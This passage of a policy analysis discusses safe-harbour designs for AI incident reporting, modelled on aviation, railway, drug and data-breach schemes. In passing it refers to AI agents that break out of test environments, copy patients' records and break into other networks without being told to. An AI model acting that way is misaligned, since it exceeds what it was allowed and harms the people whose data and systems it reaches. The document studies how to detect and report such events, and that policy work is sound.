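Legislators can combine the first two. An amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission to withhold from the public "without discretion" the notices sent to them, and to use the notices solely for the text's section on injunctions, which are court orders to stop an activity. Similar wording for AI would let an authority use a report to stop a dangerous system but not to collect a fine.

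Aviation law is an example of the third remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but has no power to regulate. Lawyers suing for damages can use its factual reports as evidence, but not its conclusions. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, companies are more willing to take part because the Board is independent and lets outside parties join its investigations.

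If a developer reports that its agent copied patients' records and confidentiality rules bar the authority from telling anyone, the hospital may never learn of the theft. The rules should therefore protect the report but let anyone use the same facts if they can establish them another way. The developer should still have to notify the victims.

### The aviation safe harbour

The best-known safe harbour is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration set it up in 1975 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report unsafe situations. It then handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, because people were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The system has received more than two million reports, according to Papernotes' summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose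 AI*.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace can send NASA a report form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the account and may call with questions. They then date the strip, send it back and store the report without the name. If the FAA later opens a case over the flight, the pilot can show the strip to prove they reported it.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using the report itself in enforcement. The exceptions are reports about accidents and crimes, which the scheme excludes. NASA passes those, with the names, to the NTSB and the Justice Department respectively. The FAA can still open a case if it learns of the event in another way, such as from radar data, and can record a violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets all of these conditions:

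- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or raise doubts about the pilot's competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have been.

The last condition would help with slow detection in AI, because a developer that wanted the protection would have to search its logs before the ten days ran out.

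The exclusions would need more work. In US aviation, an accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Most of the 2026 breakouts would not meet that definition, so their developers would remain eligible. The exclusion for crimes is harder to apply. Breaking into a computer is a crime when a person does it deliberately, so a scheme that copied the aviation wording might exclude every report of an agent that entered someone else's network. The rule would have to state that a developer is not disqualified merely because its agent broke into a network without being told to.

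It would also have to define "inadvertent". A testing firm that connects its machines to the internet by mistake would probably qualify. The case of Britain's AI Security Institute is less clear, because it gave its agents internet access on purpose but did not intend them to attack anyone. Almost every incident would qualify if the test were whether the developer intended the harm, but testing whether the developer took reasonable precautions would again give companies a reason to leave their mistakes out of the report.

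The aviation scheme mainly protects individuals, whereas AI incident laws require companies to report. Removing names from reports would hardly conceal a frontier developer, because there are only a handful of them, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is a closer model. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. This incentive does not depend on anonymity, because the FAA knows which airline is reporting.

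Copying the rules does not guarantee that companies will take part. According to Papernotes' summary, a similar scheme for railways, also run with NASA, attracted only 23 of 800 railway companies. That count may understate the scheme's reach, since those 23 companies could employ a large share of railway workers. Still, most railway companies did not join, even though the scheme was confidential and had a trusted operator. According to the summary, the aviation scheme succeeded partly because the industry was involved early, and AI companies, which compete fiercely and have few unions, may not respond as airlines did.

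GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting of AI incidents. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how AI developers would respond to them. A regulator could run one for two years, limit it to near misses and breakouts without serious harm, and check whether protected reports are more detailed than ordinary ones.

### The November 2026 recommendation

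In November, the White House task force recommended that federal agencies limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. It had warned developers a month earlier that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan. Bloomberg reported the recommendation, citing an unnamed official because the meeting was closed, and Shorouk News relayed the report in Arabic. Task force officials thought that the agencies' standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing important information. They reportedly wanted AI companies to report serious security incidents.

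Other accounts describe different beneficiaries of the liability relief. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the relief is for companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. Reuters, describing what appears to be the same meeting on 12 November, reported that participants discussed how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, relief for the attacked company would protect Hugging Face but not OpenAI, which had the information about why its agents broke out.

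Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the government's statement on the meeting did not explain which sectors would have to report, whether reporting would be voluntary, or how the protection would relate to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects companies that share information about digital threats with one another and the government, and was due to expire in December 2026. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan*, an opinion piece written before an earlier expiry date, warned that companies would lose legal protections that make sharing safer. If Congress let the law lapse, the new relief might only replace part of the protection companies already had.

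Journalists and security experts have also criticised the task force's approach. According to Infobae's summary, Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, doubted that the industry would volunteer bad news, since it had often disclosed incidents late or only after outsiders did. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators because it did not include CISA, which already works with them on cybersecurity.

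The relief also has weaknesses as an incentive. A safe harbour encourages reporting because companies that stay silent lose its protection, so granting the relief to every company that suffered an incident would remove that reason to report. The relief would also apply only to federal agencies, so states and private plaintiffs could still sue, as California is doing to OpenAI under state law. The policy would last only 12 months, which is short compared with the time an investigation can take, so a company that reported in month ten could not be sure the policy would still exist when an agency decided its case.

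An agency could fix much of this by publishing terms like those in aviation. It would not fine a company for an inadvertent incident if the company reported it within a set number of days, preserved the evidence and had a plan to prevent a repeat. The protection should depend on the date of the report, so that it continues after the 12 months end.

### Employees, victims and auditors

Safe harbours work better when a company expects someone else to report the incident. In the earlier calculation, a company facing California's maximum fine had reason to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 91%. Employees, victims and auditors can raise that chance.

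SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, among others, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover contractors, and it might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed an agent's messages on a public website. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a legal violation. But officials decided that even the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, so an employee who revealed a similar event might not be reporting a violation.

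The EU's whistleblower rules cover violations of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel for insiders since November 2025. Because the Office can also fine developers, reporting to it may lead to action sooner than reporting to an authority that can only pass tips on.

Victims often report problems only to a company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products, in which 81% of people who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. An authority that relied on victims of AI systems to report to it would probably miss most of them. It could instead require developers to submit a yearly count of complaints about agents acting without permission, and contact a company that had 300 complaints but had filed no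 incident reports. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, so providers there should already have complaints to count.

Auditors can compare a company's internal records with what it reported. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028. The federal accord with AI companies also provides for external auditors, and the companies agreed on 3 December to hire them by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is not binding, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

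An audit can be useful without covering everything. Suppose a developer's staff logged 2,000 security problems in a year, including 20 reportable incidents that the developer did not report. An auditor who read 100 entries at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 300 entries, the chance would be 96%, enough to make staying silent cost more than reporting, even in California. The auditor has to choose the entries, because a developer that picked its own sample could leave out the 20.

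An audit of logged problems would not have found the Philadelphia tip before late September because Anthropic had not yet noticed it. To shorten that delay, the auditor would have to check how the company searches its agents' transcripts, for example by planting a few artificial breakouts and counting the days until someone raises an alarm.

### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. According to Papernotes' summary, all nine have mandatory reporting, and all except workplace safety also have voluntary schemes. The paper distinguishes two goals of these schemes, learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. A single scheme rarely achieves both, because those who expect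 a fine will not report voluntarily.

The measured results in the paper and its summary support different parts of the mix.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports to the FDA about drugs and medical devices | Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in its central database |
| Reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, through more than ten sources | The FAA receives an estimated 91% of collisions |
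| Confidential aviation scheme run by NASA | More than two million reports |
| Similar scheme for railways | 23 of 800 companies joined |
| Mandatory reports of data breaches to state attorneys general | On average 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft |
| Closing a gap in those laws for encrypted data | 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches |

The 90% shows where the FDA's reports come from, not how many harmful events went unreported. The 91% for wildlife collisions is closer to what an AI regulator wants to know, and the FAA achieved it by collecting reports from many sources. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. But an agent's unwanted visit to a website may leave no visible mark, unlike a bird strike on an aircraft.

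Only the data-breach study measures whether people came to less harm. Its explanation, that companies improved their security because they expected to have to report, is plausible but unproven. It also found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and that companies there used the exemption to avoid reporting thefts in which the criminals had also taken the key. Companies could similarly avoid reporting under an AI law that requires "serious" harm or a proven link to the model.

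American car safety rules had the same weakness. When the requirements for handing over defect documents were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave investigators misleading answers. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for exactly the faults the regulator had identified. A safe harbour would not have solved this, since the companies could avoid reporting without consequence.

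The best-supported approach combines a mandatory duty to report serious harm, precisely defined and enforced by a regulator, with a separate protected channel for near misses and minor breakouts. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also favours combining kinds of reporting, and warns that the lack of a shared framework in American healthcare led to fragmented and inconsistent data. Both channels should therefore use the same fields and event identifiers, even if different bodies run them.

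AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA. Within the US government, NIST comes closest, because it writes standards and cannot fine anyone. But the federal key practices also direct voluntary reports to the NSA, and the White House task force is building its own reporting system. According to Shorouk News, the task force includes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which has been preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. Developers might reasonably hesitate to send the task force candid accounts of near misses when one of its members heads an agency that could sue them.

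The EU has a simpler version of the same problem, because the AI Office both receives reports and recommends or prepares enforcement by the Commission. The EU could send near-miss reports to a body without powers over AI developers, such as ENISA, which could pass patterns to the Office without company names. There are so few developers that the Office might still guess which company was involved, so the law would also need to bar it from using those patterns to open a case.

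*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that an agency may not seek reports if it thinks a rising number of incidents will make it look ineffective. An authority whose budget or reputation depends on a low count is poorly placed to ask companies for more reports, and a separate operator such as NASA has less to lose from a high count.
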